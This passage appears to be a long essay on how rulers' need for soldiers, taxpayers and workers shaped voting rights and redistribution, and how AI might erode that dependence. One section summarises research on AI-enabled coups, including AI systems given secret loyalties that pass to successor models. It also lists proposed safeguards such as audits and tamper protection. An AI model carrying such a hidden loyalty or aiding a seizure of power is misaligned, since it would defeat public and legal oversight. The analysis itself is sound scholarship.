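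Differences between countries also suggest that fear of revolt doesn't fully explain redistribution. Ova compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. Before taxes and benefits, the figures for 2019 are almost the same in the United States (0.505), the United Kingdom (0.508) and Finland (0.512). Afterwards they are 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent revolution. For that to explain these figures, rich Finns would have to be much more afraid of an uprising than rich Americans. Differences in parties, trade unions and ideas of fairness, which the model leaves out, seem a likelier explanation.

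## Armies, the vote and soldiers who refuse orders

Ordinary soldiers barely appear in these models, although rulers have depended on them more directly than on almost anyone else. A state needs people who will risk their lives for it in war, and may have to offer them something in return. It also needs people who will fire on their neighbours during an uprising. If machines could do both jobs, the public would lose two kinds of leverage, which have quite different histories.

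### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that transport and communications were the main influence on how many soldiers a state called up. Before the railway, an army hauled its supplies by wagon or took food from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stopped. Trains, which France first used on a large scale in its Italian campaign of 1859, could feed and move millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. In the late twentieth century, satellites, lasers and computers let states hit distant targets precisely, so they had less reason to send huge numbers of men to the front.

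The table gives their figures for years in which a great power was at war.

| Century | Average army | Average share of population | Largest army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 362,000 |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 732,000 |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 2.0 million |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 3.4% | 12.5 million |

The share of the population in the army is the better guide to how much a state depended on its people. It hardly changed for three centuries and then doubled. Even the French revolutionary army, which historians often treat as the first mass army, took in only 2.7% of the population at its peak in 1794, a year after the government declared that the whole nation could be called on to fight. By 1797 the share had fallen by about half. In the First World War it passed 15%.

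Onorato and colleagues then compared each country's wartime armies before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. They found no measurable change after 1789. After 1859, armies were about 2 million larger on average, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million and their share of the population fell by 2 points, almost to its level before the railway.

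Many things changed around those dates, so they also looked at the length of each country's railways and when it acquired cruise missiles. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy. Countries with cruise missiles mobilised 1.3 percentage points less of their population, or about 3 points less after the same adjustments.

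States that wanted big armies might have built railways for that purpose, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of railways on army size. However, governments that expected war tended to nationalise their railways, and nationalised networks grew more slowly than private ones. Britain provides another check, because trains could supply an army but not a fleet. Between 1813 and 1917, the British navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%.

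The missile result is much less certain. It disappears if one leaves out both world wars, and Onorato and colleagues found no significant link between missiles and the end of conscription. Great powers may have kept smaller armies since 1970 mainly because they haven't fought one another.

The same data provide weak evidence that consent is useful in war. Democracies mobilised a share of their population 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than other states did in similar circumstances. People may fight more willingly for a government they can vote out, or governments that expected to need many soldiers may have already given them the vote.

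### Trading the vote for soldiers

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer a model of the second possibility. A rich elite governs a country that fights its wars with an army of poorer citizens. Each soldier can fight hard, which is dangerous and exhausting, or hold back. Officers can't watch everyone, so the state catches only some of those who hold back, and it punishes them by cutting them off from all future payments. In simplified notation, a soldier fights hard if

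$$\delta\,p\,L\ge c$$

where $\delta$ is again the weight people give to the future, $p$ is the chance of being caught, $L$ is the value of everything a shirker would lose and $c$ is the cost of fighting hard. If the state catches one shirker in five, even a very patient soldier must stand to lose benefits worth five times that cost. A soldier who expects nothing from the state has nothing to lose, so he holds back. If too many do so, the country loses the war and the enemy takes a share of everyone's income from then on.

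The elite therefore wants to promise its soldiers money, but, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a promise of the vote is more credible than a promise of payments. After a war comes a tense period in which another war is fairly likely, and then perhaps a long calm. If the elite stops the payments during the calm, the soldiers can retaliate only by fighting badly in the next war, which may be decades away. The elite keeps its promise to extend the vote because that promise falls due right after the war, when the elite may soon need the soldiers again.

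How much the elite concedes depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers nothing and accepts the risk. If defeat would be ruinous, soldiers can believe a promise of money because the elite wouldn't dare to break it. The elite extends the vote only when the danger lies between these extremes and fighting demands so much of soldiers that smaller payments won't persuade them. According to Ticchi and Vindigni, greater inequality makes either concession less likely. They use the theory to explain why Prussia gave its citizens social and economic reforms but very little political power.

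None of this applies to a small professional army, which fights for wages, nor would it apply to an army of machines, because a drone has no $c$ for the state to compensate. The model is less useful for predicting what would happen to people who already have the vote, because Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite can never take it back.

The historical evidence suggests a link between mass mobilisation and the vote. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13% of its population, and Germany and France mobilised roughly 20% of theirs. Many European countries adopted universal suffrage during the war or soon after it. However, these included Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which stayed neutral. Some of them had called up troops in case of invasion, so the theory might still apply, but their governments did not have to persuade soldiers to fight.

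### A worldwide test

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and the vote across the world from 1817 to about 2000. They compared two explanations. In one, the state gives conscripts the vote as a fair return for risking their lives. In the other, it grants the vote because it has armed and organised many men who could turn against it, especially when they come home.

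They looked only at countries where some men still lacked the vote for reasons of class or wealth. That left 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year) and 47 extensions of the vote to more men. After adjustments for income, urbanisation, economic growth, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals, the chance of an extension in any given year was:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
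| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the combination of conscription and war was clearly linked to extensions of the vote. Conscription in peacetime made no statistically significant difference. As a check, Ingesson and colleagues ran the same test on reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom almost no state conscripted, and found no such effect. This makes it less likely that war and conscription merely coincided with a general mood for reform. But with only 47 extensions in all, the 11.9% figure must rest on a small number of wars, so its exact size is not very reliable.

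Conscription was not linked to transitions from dictatorship to democracy, even just after a war, when returning soldiers should have been most threatening. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that the exchange of service for the vote explains the pattern better than fear of armed men. Canada is a clear example of this exchange. In 1917 its government could not recruit enough volunteers, and it gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21.

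The vote sometimes gave people little power over their government. Bismarck gave it to all German men over 25 in 1871, just after the war with France, but the emperor still chose the chancellor. German conscripts thus gained a vote for a parliament that couldn't remove the government. If military need won people the vote but little else, it can explain only part of how modern democracies came about.

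### Mass armies shrank, but the vote survived

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. The United States had lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting eighteen-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended. The last extension of the vote that Ingesson and colleagues recorded came in Brazil in 1985, when mass armies were already in decline. If governments granted the vote because they needed soldiers, it is unclear why people kept it when that need declined.

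One answer is that institutions outlast the reasons for creating them. To take the vote away lawfully, a government needs the support of politicians elected by the people who would lose it. Military need could therefore explain why people got the vote but not why they keep it. The British and American records fit this well, but both governments always needed workers, taxpayers and police officers, so neither case can show that institutions alone would have protected the vote.

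That remaining dependence could be the explanation. Onorato and colleagues counted only troops meant for use against foreign enemies, not police. A cruise missile may replace many soldiers at the front, but it can't clear a crowd from a square or guard a ministry. States therefore became less dependent on soldiers for fighting each other but still needed people to keep order at home.

Another possible but weak defence is that too little time has passed. Countries where some men still lacked the vote extended it about once every 29 country-years. If governments that stopped needing mass armies withdrew the vote at even a third of that rate, twenty of them should have produced about a dozen cases over fifty years.

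The vote may have survived but lost some of its value. Ingesson and colleagues cite Scheve and Stasavage, who found that governments raised taxes on the rich in both world wars to compensate for the sacrifices of those who fought. The top rate of US federal income tax has fallen from 70% in the 1970s to 37%. This may be because the rich feel they owe less to people who no longer fight for them, but competition between countries for investment and a change in economic opinion would explain the fall at least as well.

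The record since 1970 is good evidence against the simple view that voting rights rise and fall with an army's need for men. It is much weaker evidence that voting rights would survive advanced AI, which could reduce the need for soldiers, police, workers and taxpayers at once. The decline of the mass army may also not be permanent. If it came mainly from peace between the great powers, governments may have kept expecting to need mass armies again.

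### When soldiers refuse

A volunteer army can still disobey, and the fear of disobedience may restrain a ruler long after conscription ends. The Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019) describes a study by political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory. They found that the nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often.

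Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns partly to defections from the security forces. They argue that such campaigns are more likely than armed ones to win over soldiers and officials. Soldiers who come under attack tend to side with the government, whereas an order to shoot unarmed people can turn them against it. E-International Relations' review of the later book of the same title reports that defections raised a campaign's chance of success by 60%. Levine's summary of the book instead gives 60% as the share of larger nonviolent campaigns that brought about defections. Both figures are provisional because the book has had an erratum since 2026.

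Even with exact figures, it would be uncertain whether defections caused governments to fall or the reverse. Some soldiers desert a government because it is already falling and they don't want to be on the losing side. On the other hand, counting defections misses the cases where a ruler expected the troops to refuse and never gave the order.

Two failed coups show how soldiers can help stop a seizure of power by refusing orders. In April 1961, a group of French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle forbade soldiers by radio to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their own transistor radios, and Ingesson and colleagues attribute the coup's failure to the conscripts' refusal to follow their immediate superiors. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around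 the Russian parliament, the special forces who were supposed to storm it held back, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

Such refusals are less common than these cases suggest. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies suffered as many coups as other democracies. Conscripts helped to overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, and Argentina had conscription throughout its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976. A conscript may support the coup. Even if he doesn't, he can't easily find out whether the rest of his unit would also refuse, and refusing alone is dangerous. De Gaulle's broadcast helped because every soldier who heard it knew that others had heard it too. Ingesson and colleagues think officers' attitudes matter more than how the army recruits its soldiers.

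Human soldiers protect the public unreliably, but an automated force would not protect it at all unless someone designed it to. Peaceful protesters facing armed drones would lose one of the main advantages that Chenoweth and Stephan found in nonviolence. They could still win support abroad, or strike if anyone still needed their work.

### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this argument to a sudden seizure of power. They argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup, and that this could happen in an established democracy.

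They are concerned with three situations. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey that leader personally, whatever the law requires. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which might be hard to detect and which the system might pass on to successors it helps build. Or a few people at a developer or in a government could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. The danger could therefore come from a head of state, a general or a company executive.

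Their proposals are meant to restore the missing check. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company that made them asks, and military systems should put the law before any individual's orders. Developers should let outsiders audit their models for secret loyalties and should protect the models from tampering by staff. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup, and give legislatures more oversight. Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest systems so that each can monitor the others. Some of these rules would limit what a government can do with systems it has paid for, an issue that has already caused conflict over military AI contracts.

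A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders could protect the public better than the conscripts of Chile or Argentina did, because it wouldn't be swayed by fear of a court martial or doubt about what the rest of its unit would do. But a thousand copies of one system would probably all refuse or all obey, so whoever could retrain the system would control the entire force. A general can't change the minds of 100,000 soldiers overnight. The rules about tampering and multiple suppliers therefore matter as much as the rule about obeying the law.

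Requiring military AI to follow the law is also a limited safeguard. A government that controlled parliament and the courts could legalize repression, and a law-following machine would then carry it out. Human soldiers sometimes refuse legal orders they find shameful. Designers could try to make military AI refuse such orders too, but most governments would hesitate to buy weapons that might disobey a lawful order, and voters might reasonably agree with them.

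### How far armies still need people

Armed forces are adopting AI quickly. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) puts global military spending on AI at $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023. Ukraine has probably gone furthest in replacing soldiers at the front with machines. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's account of an operation in which Ukrainian forces took an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. He also said robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months, or about 240 a day.

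Unmanned vehicles have nobody inside, but people still plan their missions, steer many of them and keep them repaired, charged and armed. In some tasks AI has replaced office staff more than fighters. According to cep, an Israeli system called Habsora recommended bombing targets in Gaza faster than any team of analysts could. Pilots and commanders could still refuse to carry out those strikes, but faster recommendations leave less time to question each one.

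Weapons that choose their own targets have so far worked best in narrow settings such as air defence, where the targets are fast-moving objects in the sky. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes proposals to extend them to ground operations and cities, and warns that nobody can reliably predict how AI will behave in conditions unlike its training conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that such weapons can erode human oversight. An angry crowd in a capital city, with government supporters, journalists and off-duty police mixed in, would be a very hard environment for them.

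But this unreliability may hold back a lawful army more than a dictator. An army that follows the laws of war has to tell fighters from bystanders, while a ruler who wants to frighten people off the streets may not care about the difference. Unreliable weapons would still endanger such a ruler if they attacked his own guards or shut down when he needed them.

A ruler wouldn't need to automate everything. Suppose drones let 5,000 people control a country that once took 100,000 soldiers and police. The ruler could fill those 5,000 jobs with well-paid relatives, party members and people from a favoured region. Conscripts bring the views of ordinary families into the army, but a hand-picked staff would do so much less. These operators and technicians could still bring the ruler down by refusing to work, but they would be much less likely to do it on the public's behalf.

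## Taxes, oil and accountability

The ruler would have to pay those operators, and most governments get their money by taxing the population. Many historians and political scientists think ordinary people first gained a say in government through taxation. If AI companies supplied the money instead, people could lose that say. Oil revenue has already allowed some governments to tax their people lightly, though researchers disagree about what this precedent shows.

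### What taxpayers can bargain with

European rulers once lived largely on rent from their own land, the sale of public offices and the profit from minting coins. In the early modern period, wars became too expensive to fund this way, and most rulers began to tax their subjects systematically. In the standard account, which Weigel (2020) summarises in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, subjects resisted paying until rulers made concessions, and rulers ended up with more tax and taxpayers with more influence. Political scientists call this tax bargaining.

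The bargain depends on how much the ruler needs the money. If a quarter of taxpayers stop paying, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes loses 20% of its budget and has to negotiate or send in troops. One that gets 10% from taxes loses 2.5% and can probably wait. The bargain also depends on what taxpayers want. People who have paid, or who expect a tax collector, have a reason to ask what the government does with the money. It is harder for individuals to refuse today because employers deduct much of the tax before workers see it. Taxpayers now bargain more by voting, working less or moving their money elsewhere.

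*No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) disputes this history, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong and that scholars are wrong to trace it to weak rulers short of money. The Middle East offers another reason for doubt. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not go on to ask for democracy.

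The opposite case is the rentier state. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the modern idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Iran's oil money came from foreigners, went straight to the state and had little to do with the rest of the economy. Mahdavy observed that a government with such an income could expand without taxing its citizens, which made it independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed the old slogan to "no representation without taxation".

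### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross was the first to test the idea carefully across the world, with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10, measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP, and checked whether those exports predicted its score five years later. He adjusted for income, earlier democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its earnings mostly go to private sellers.

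The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. The model predicts a loss of 0.93 points after five years if the country's income had been $800 per person, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Ross also tested how oil has this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the oil effect by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6%. So low taxes seem to matter, but they explain only a small part of the pattern. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead, which suggests that people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

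A more serious problem, reported in a footnote to Ross's paper, is that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil-rich countries might therefore be undemocratic for older reasons unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries through time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Nineteen became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

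Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo should not have compared each country with its own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states became much more so, and Haber and Menaldo's comparison missed that difference.

Andersen and Ross also pointed out that most of the two centuries of data can't be used to test oil's effect on democracy. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries' rate was more than twice that of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

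Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the oil fields or forced better terms. By one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they cannot prove this was the cause, and the oil price also rose sharply in those years.

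The size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because both figures combine dictatorships, which oil helps to survive, with democracies, which oil does not affect on average.

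Better data support their explanation. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, blame much of the dispute on poor figures for government revenue, which led many researchers to use a country's resource income instead. With improved figures, they found a large political resource curse across a wide range of statistical methods. Changes in the government's own revenue, rather than in the country's resource income, drove the effect. For AI, this suggests that it matters greatly whether the profits stay with private companies or go to the state.

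Smith and Waldner still doubt that the curse is general. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, as have the long-standing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia. In their view, any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Larger neighbours tended to absorb small sheikhdoms without oil or a foreign protector, so these never appear in the data as countries that might have become democratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a curse.

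In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) nevertheless sees robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This narrower claim has better support than the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and it is less alarming for people who already live in a democracy.

### Norway and Kuwait

Before oil exports began in 1946, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money. In 1938 the merchants pressed the family into accepting an elected council. The emir dissolved it within the year, but he still needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwaitis today pay no personal income tax, and many work for the state.

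Even so, Kuwaitis kept making political demands. They have elected a parliament since 1963, and it has often challenged ministers. Emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. During the Iraqi occupation of 1990, the exiled emir promised to restore parliament. He had oil revenue and did not need his people's taxes, but in the war he needed their loyalty as well as foreign armies.

Norway found oil in 1969, about 85 years after its parliament won control over the government. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, puts the money into a national fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases. In 1995, fuel exports equaled 13% of GDP in Norway and 46% in Kuwait.

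Norway is often cited as proof that strong institutions can withstand the resource curse, but its government also kept relying on taxpayers, so its case cannot show whether institutions or taxation protected its democracy. Timor-Leste is a better test of institutions alone. It has funded most of its budget from oil and gas since soon after independence in 2002, and it has continued to hold competitive elections and change governments peacefully. This is limited evidence, because Timor-Leste is one small, young country and its government still needs soldiers, police and officials.

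### A first tax in Kananga

Weigel used an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, to test whether taxes cause people to demand more of their government, which is hard to establish from cross-country statistics. In 2016, the provincial government began its first citywide attempt to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and it randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods would go first. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house, asked for the money and gave receipts. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, but almost nobody did.

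The campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then measured political participation by whether residents attended town hall meetings with officials or left an anonymous evaluation of the government in a box in the city centre. Both took time and often a bus fare, and the average participant gave up about a day's household income. Participation was about 5 percentage points (31%) higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. Weigel measured it an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

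Surprisingly, people who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who had refused. Participation was instead associated with being on the register. Most comments at the meetings demanded better services or more inclusive politics in exchange for future payment. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This looks like bargaining, in which people withhold money until they get something for it. But some people took part after paying, when they had nothing left to withhold. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to see the government as more capable and less corrupt, so some may have decided it was now worth talking to.

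Weigel describes earlier research that compared taxes with windfalls in more artificial settings, using laboratory games that imitate taxation and surveys that remind people how much of the government's revenue comes from taxes. Such experiments can change the source of the money while keeping the amount the same, which a real tax campaign cannot do. One theory behind them is that people feel a tax as a personal loss and so watch more closely how the government spends it. The Kananga results do not support this theory, because people who had paid the tax were no more active than neighbours who had not.

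The experiment is good evidence that asking for taxes can lead people to demand more from their rulers, but it provides little evidence on whether rulers then give them more. Weigel measured what residents did and believed, not whether the government improved services or shared power. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out that a first tax campaign also cannot show what happens once people are used to paying. AI would instead reduce the taxes of people who have paid them all their lives, and who may still expect a say after the government stops needing their money.

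### How closely AI income resembles oil

The case for treating AI like oil depends on where the income comes from and who receives it. The table compares oil with AI as it is now and as it might be after full automation.

| | Oil | AI now | AI after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Large at first, with low running costs | Constant spending on new models and chips | Still needed, but machines do the work |
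| People needed to produce it | Few | Engineers, chip makers, builders and power workers | Very few |
| Customers | Mostly foreign | Firms and households | Owners, governments and other machines |
| Who receives most of the profit | The state, since the 1970s | Private companies | Depends on taxes and ownership |
| Effect on other workers | Their jobs mostly remain | Some lose their jobs | Most are no longer needed |

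An AI model soon loses value because competitors release better or cheaper ones, whereas an oil field keeps most of its value even if its owner does nothing for a year. A government that relied on AI for its revenue would therefore have to keep investors, engineers and chip suppliers willing to cooperate. These groups would have leverage over the government, but most people do not belong to any of them.

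As long as households and the firms that employ them buy most AI services, a fall in their incomes reduces the government's AI revenue. The government therefore depends on the public more than most oil states do, because those states export much of their oil. But Saint-Paul's model of oligarchs gives reason to doubt that the need for customers would protect people for long.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that full automation would remove most of these differences. Machines could design the chips, build the power stations and improve the models, and the tax base outside the AI industry would shrink. This reply is good for the long term but weaker for the years before full automation, when the people who build and buy AI could still use their leverage to obtain lasting guarantees.

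For now, AI profits go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Oil had no measurable effect on transitions to democracy in that period, but the similarity may not last. Governments then could tax farmers, traders and workers, whereas AI could eliminate the wages that modern governments tax. A government that lost this revenue would have to tax AI or cut services, and if it taxed AI heavily, it would come to resemble a rentier state.

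Where AI develops may matter as much as how it earns money. Much of the industry is in established democracies, and on average oil has not harmed countries that were already democratic. This is probably the strongest argument against treating the resource curse as a forecast for AI. Yet nearly all of those democracies, including Norway, still needed their people as workers and taxpayers. Their experience therefore shows only that democracies can survive a large new source of revenue while they still depend on the old ones.

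### Taxing work and taxing AI

Governments would lose a lot of revenue if wages fell. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. In the United States, income tax and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. These figures somewhat overstate how much governments depend on taxing work, because income tax also falls on dividends and rents.

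*Position*, the 2026 paper on taxing AI, uses a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If workers receive 60% of national income, the limit is about 46% of GDP. If their share falls to 10%, the limit falls to 9.5%, and at 1% it is about 1%, so no tax rate on wages could then pay for a modern state.

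Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn much less from work but still account for most consumption, so governments can tax what they buy. In the second, AI systems both produce and consume most resources, and governments have to tax the AI capital itself. Taxing consumption would still raise revenue, but if people lived on payments from the state, it would do little to make governments accountable to them, because the tax would only take back some of what the state had given them.

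*Position* proposes a "token tax" for the first stage. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. Under a 10% tax, a developer that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the model. Collecting the tax there would help countries that use a lot of AI but have few chips or developers, and companies would gain less by shifting their profits to places with low taxes.

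Collecting the tax would be difficult, because only the developer sees everything its model does, and it could underreport tokens. *Position* proposes requiring the cloud companies that run the models to check the count. If that failed, the fallback would be a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, an inspection of the system itself. Companies that run models on their own computers remain an unsolved problem. Another option is to tax the number of calculations a chip performs. This can also be audited, but the paper considers it more likely to discourage innovation.

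The token tax's larger weakness is that it would apply only to AI services sold to final consumers, a limit meant to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced 5,000 clerks with AI would pay no token tax, and the government would lose the income tax those clerks had paid. The token tax could raise useful revenue, but it could not replace taxes on labour unless governments extended it to business use or set a very high rate.

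No tax on AI would by itself restore the bargain between citizens and the state. If a few developers and cloud companies paid most of the tax, they could threaten to withhold it, which would put them in much the same position as Kuwait's merchants before oil. If Boucoyannis is right, it is important that the state be strong enough to tax them anyway, since a government that has to ask its largest companies for money may end up answering to them.

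A government could instead pay each citizen a share of AI revenue and then tax part of it back. In Kananga, people became more active after the state had registered them and asked for money, whether or not they paid. Sending everyone a visible payment and a tax bill might lead people to ask more questions about public spending. Citizens would still lack the leverage that earlier taxpayers had, because the state would receive the money first and could keep it.

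## When elites needed workers more, and when they needed them less

Landlords depended on people's work long before governments taxed wages. Plagues, new industries and new machines have sometimes changed the value of that work quickly, so historians can compare how elites treated workers before and after. Dependence alone did not reliably protect people. Workers often did not gain freedom when they became more valuable or lose it when they became less so, and employers who badly needed workers sometimes used force to keep them.

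### The Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed 30 to 60% of Europe's population and left its land and buildings intact. In western Europe, workers earned higher real wages for about 250 years, and lords gave up many of the labour services that peasants had owed them. In much of eastern Europe, landlords tied peasants more tightly to their estates over the following centuries and made them work more days without pay, a change historians call the second serfdom.

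Gingerich and Vogler (2021) studied the German-speaking lands, where the plague devastated much of the west and southwest but largely spared many places in the east. They argue that lords' reactions depended on how many workers died. After a small loss, lords could agree not to hire one another's runaways and could afford to guard the remaining workers. After a very large loss, a lord who kept such an agreement risked letting his crop rot in the field. Lords therefore started competing for workers, and serfdom gave way to something closer to free labour.

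To test this, Gingerich and Vogler scored each place by how deadly the nearby outbreaks were, then compared places whose scores differed by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread. In the 1871 election, the Conservative Party, which defended the landed nobility's privileges, did 11 to 14 percentage points worse in districts where the outbreaks had been deadlier. Land ownership was also more equal there. In July 1932, more than 500 years after the plague, the Nazi vote was still 3 to 9 points lower in the harder-hit places.

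East and west Germany also diverged in many other ways over those centuries, including in religion and grain trade. The 1871 results hold after adjusting for Prussian rule and the share of Catholics, but no adjustment can account for every difference. An earlier result is easier to connect to the plague. Among 325 towns, those with more exposure to the plague were more likely to introduce elections for a mayor or council between 1300 and 1500, although the link was weaker in some tests that adjusted for geography and trade. Usually only men with property could vote in these elections.

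### Why a shortage can bring both higher pay and more force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how the same labor shortage could free peasants in one place and bind them in another. A worker in their model can turn down a job and leave, perhaps for a town, where life would be worth $\bar u$. The employer can lower the value of leaving by $g$, whether by hiring guards, confiscating papers or paying for friendly courts, so the worker accepts any job worth at least $\bar u-g$.

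By working harder, the worker raises the chance $a$ of a good harvest. In the simplest case the employer pays a wage only after a good harvest, and expects a profit of

$$a(V-\bar u+g)-a\left[c(a)+(1-a)c'(a)\right]-k(g)$$

Here $V$ is the value of a good harvest, $c(a)$ is what the effort costs the worker, and $k(g)$ is what coercion costs the employer. The square brackets contain the extra pay needed to make the worker try that hard. One more unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage by one unit, which saves money only when there is a wage to pay. The employer therefore adds coercion until its marginal cost equals the chance of paying:

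$$k'(g)=a$$

So employers who want more effort also use more force.

A labour shortage affects the first term of the profit formula in two ways. Fewer workers grow less grain, which raises the price of grain and therefore $V$. Towns also need workers, which raises $\bar u$. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Western peasants could often flee to a town. In the east, where towns were fewer and weaker, the shortage probably raised grain prices more than it improved peasants' alternatives.

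Pay and coercion can even rise together. An employer who wants hard work has to reward success more often, so average pay may go up. But the worker's overall welfare is $\bar u-g$, which falls as coercion increases. This fits the finding, cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, that forced labourers have often earned about as much as similar free workers.

*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) tested the theory in Estonia with thousands of records of the work that serfs owed their manors. Plagues struck in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12, and the death toll varied greatly from place to place. Where more people died, landlords demanded substantially more work from the survivors. The serfs' lack of alternatives strengthened the effect, because the German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways.

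The last of these plagues killed an estimated 57% of Estonia's population. By Gingerich and Vogler's reasoning, a loss that large should have broken the landlords' agreement, but the agreement held. Whether the survivors had somewhere else to go seems to have mattered more than how scarce they were.

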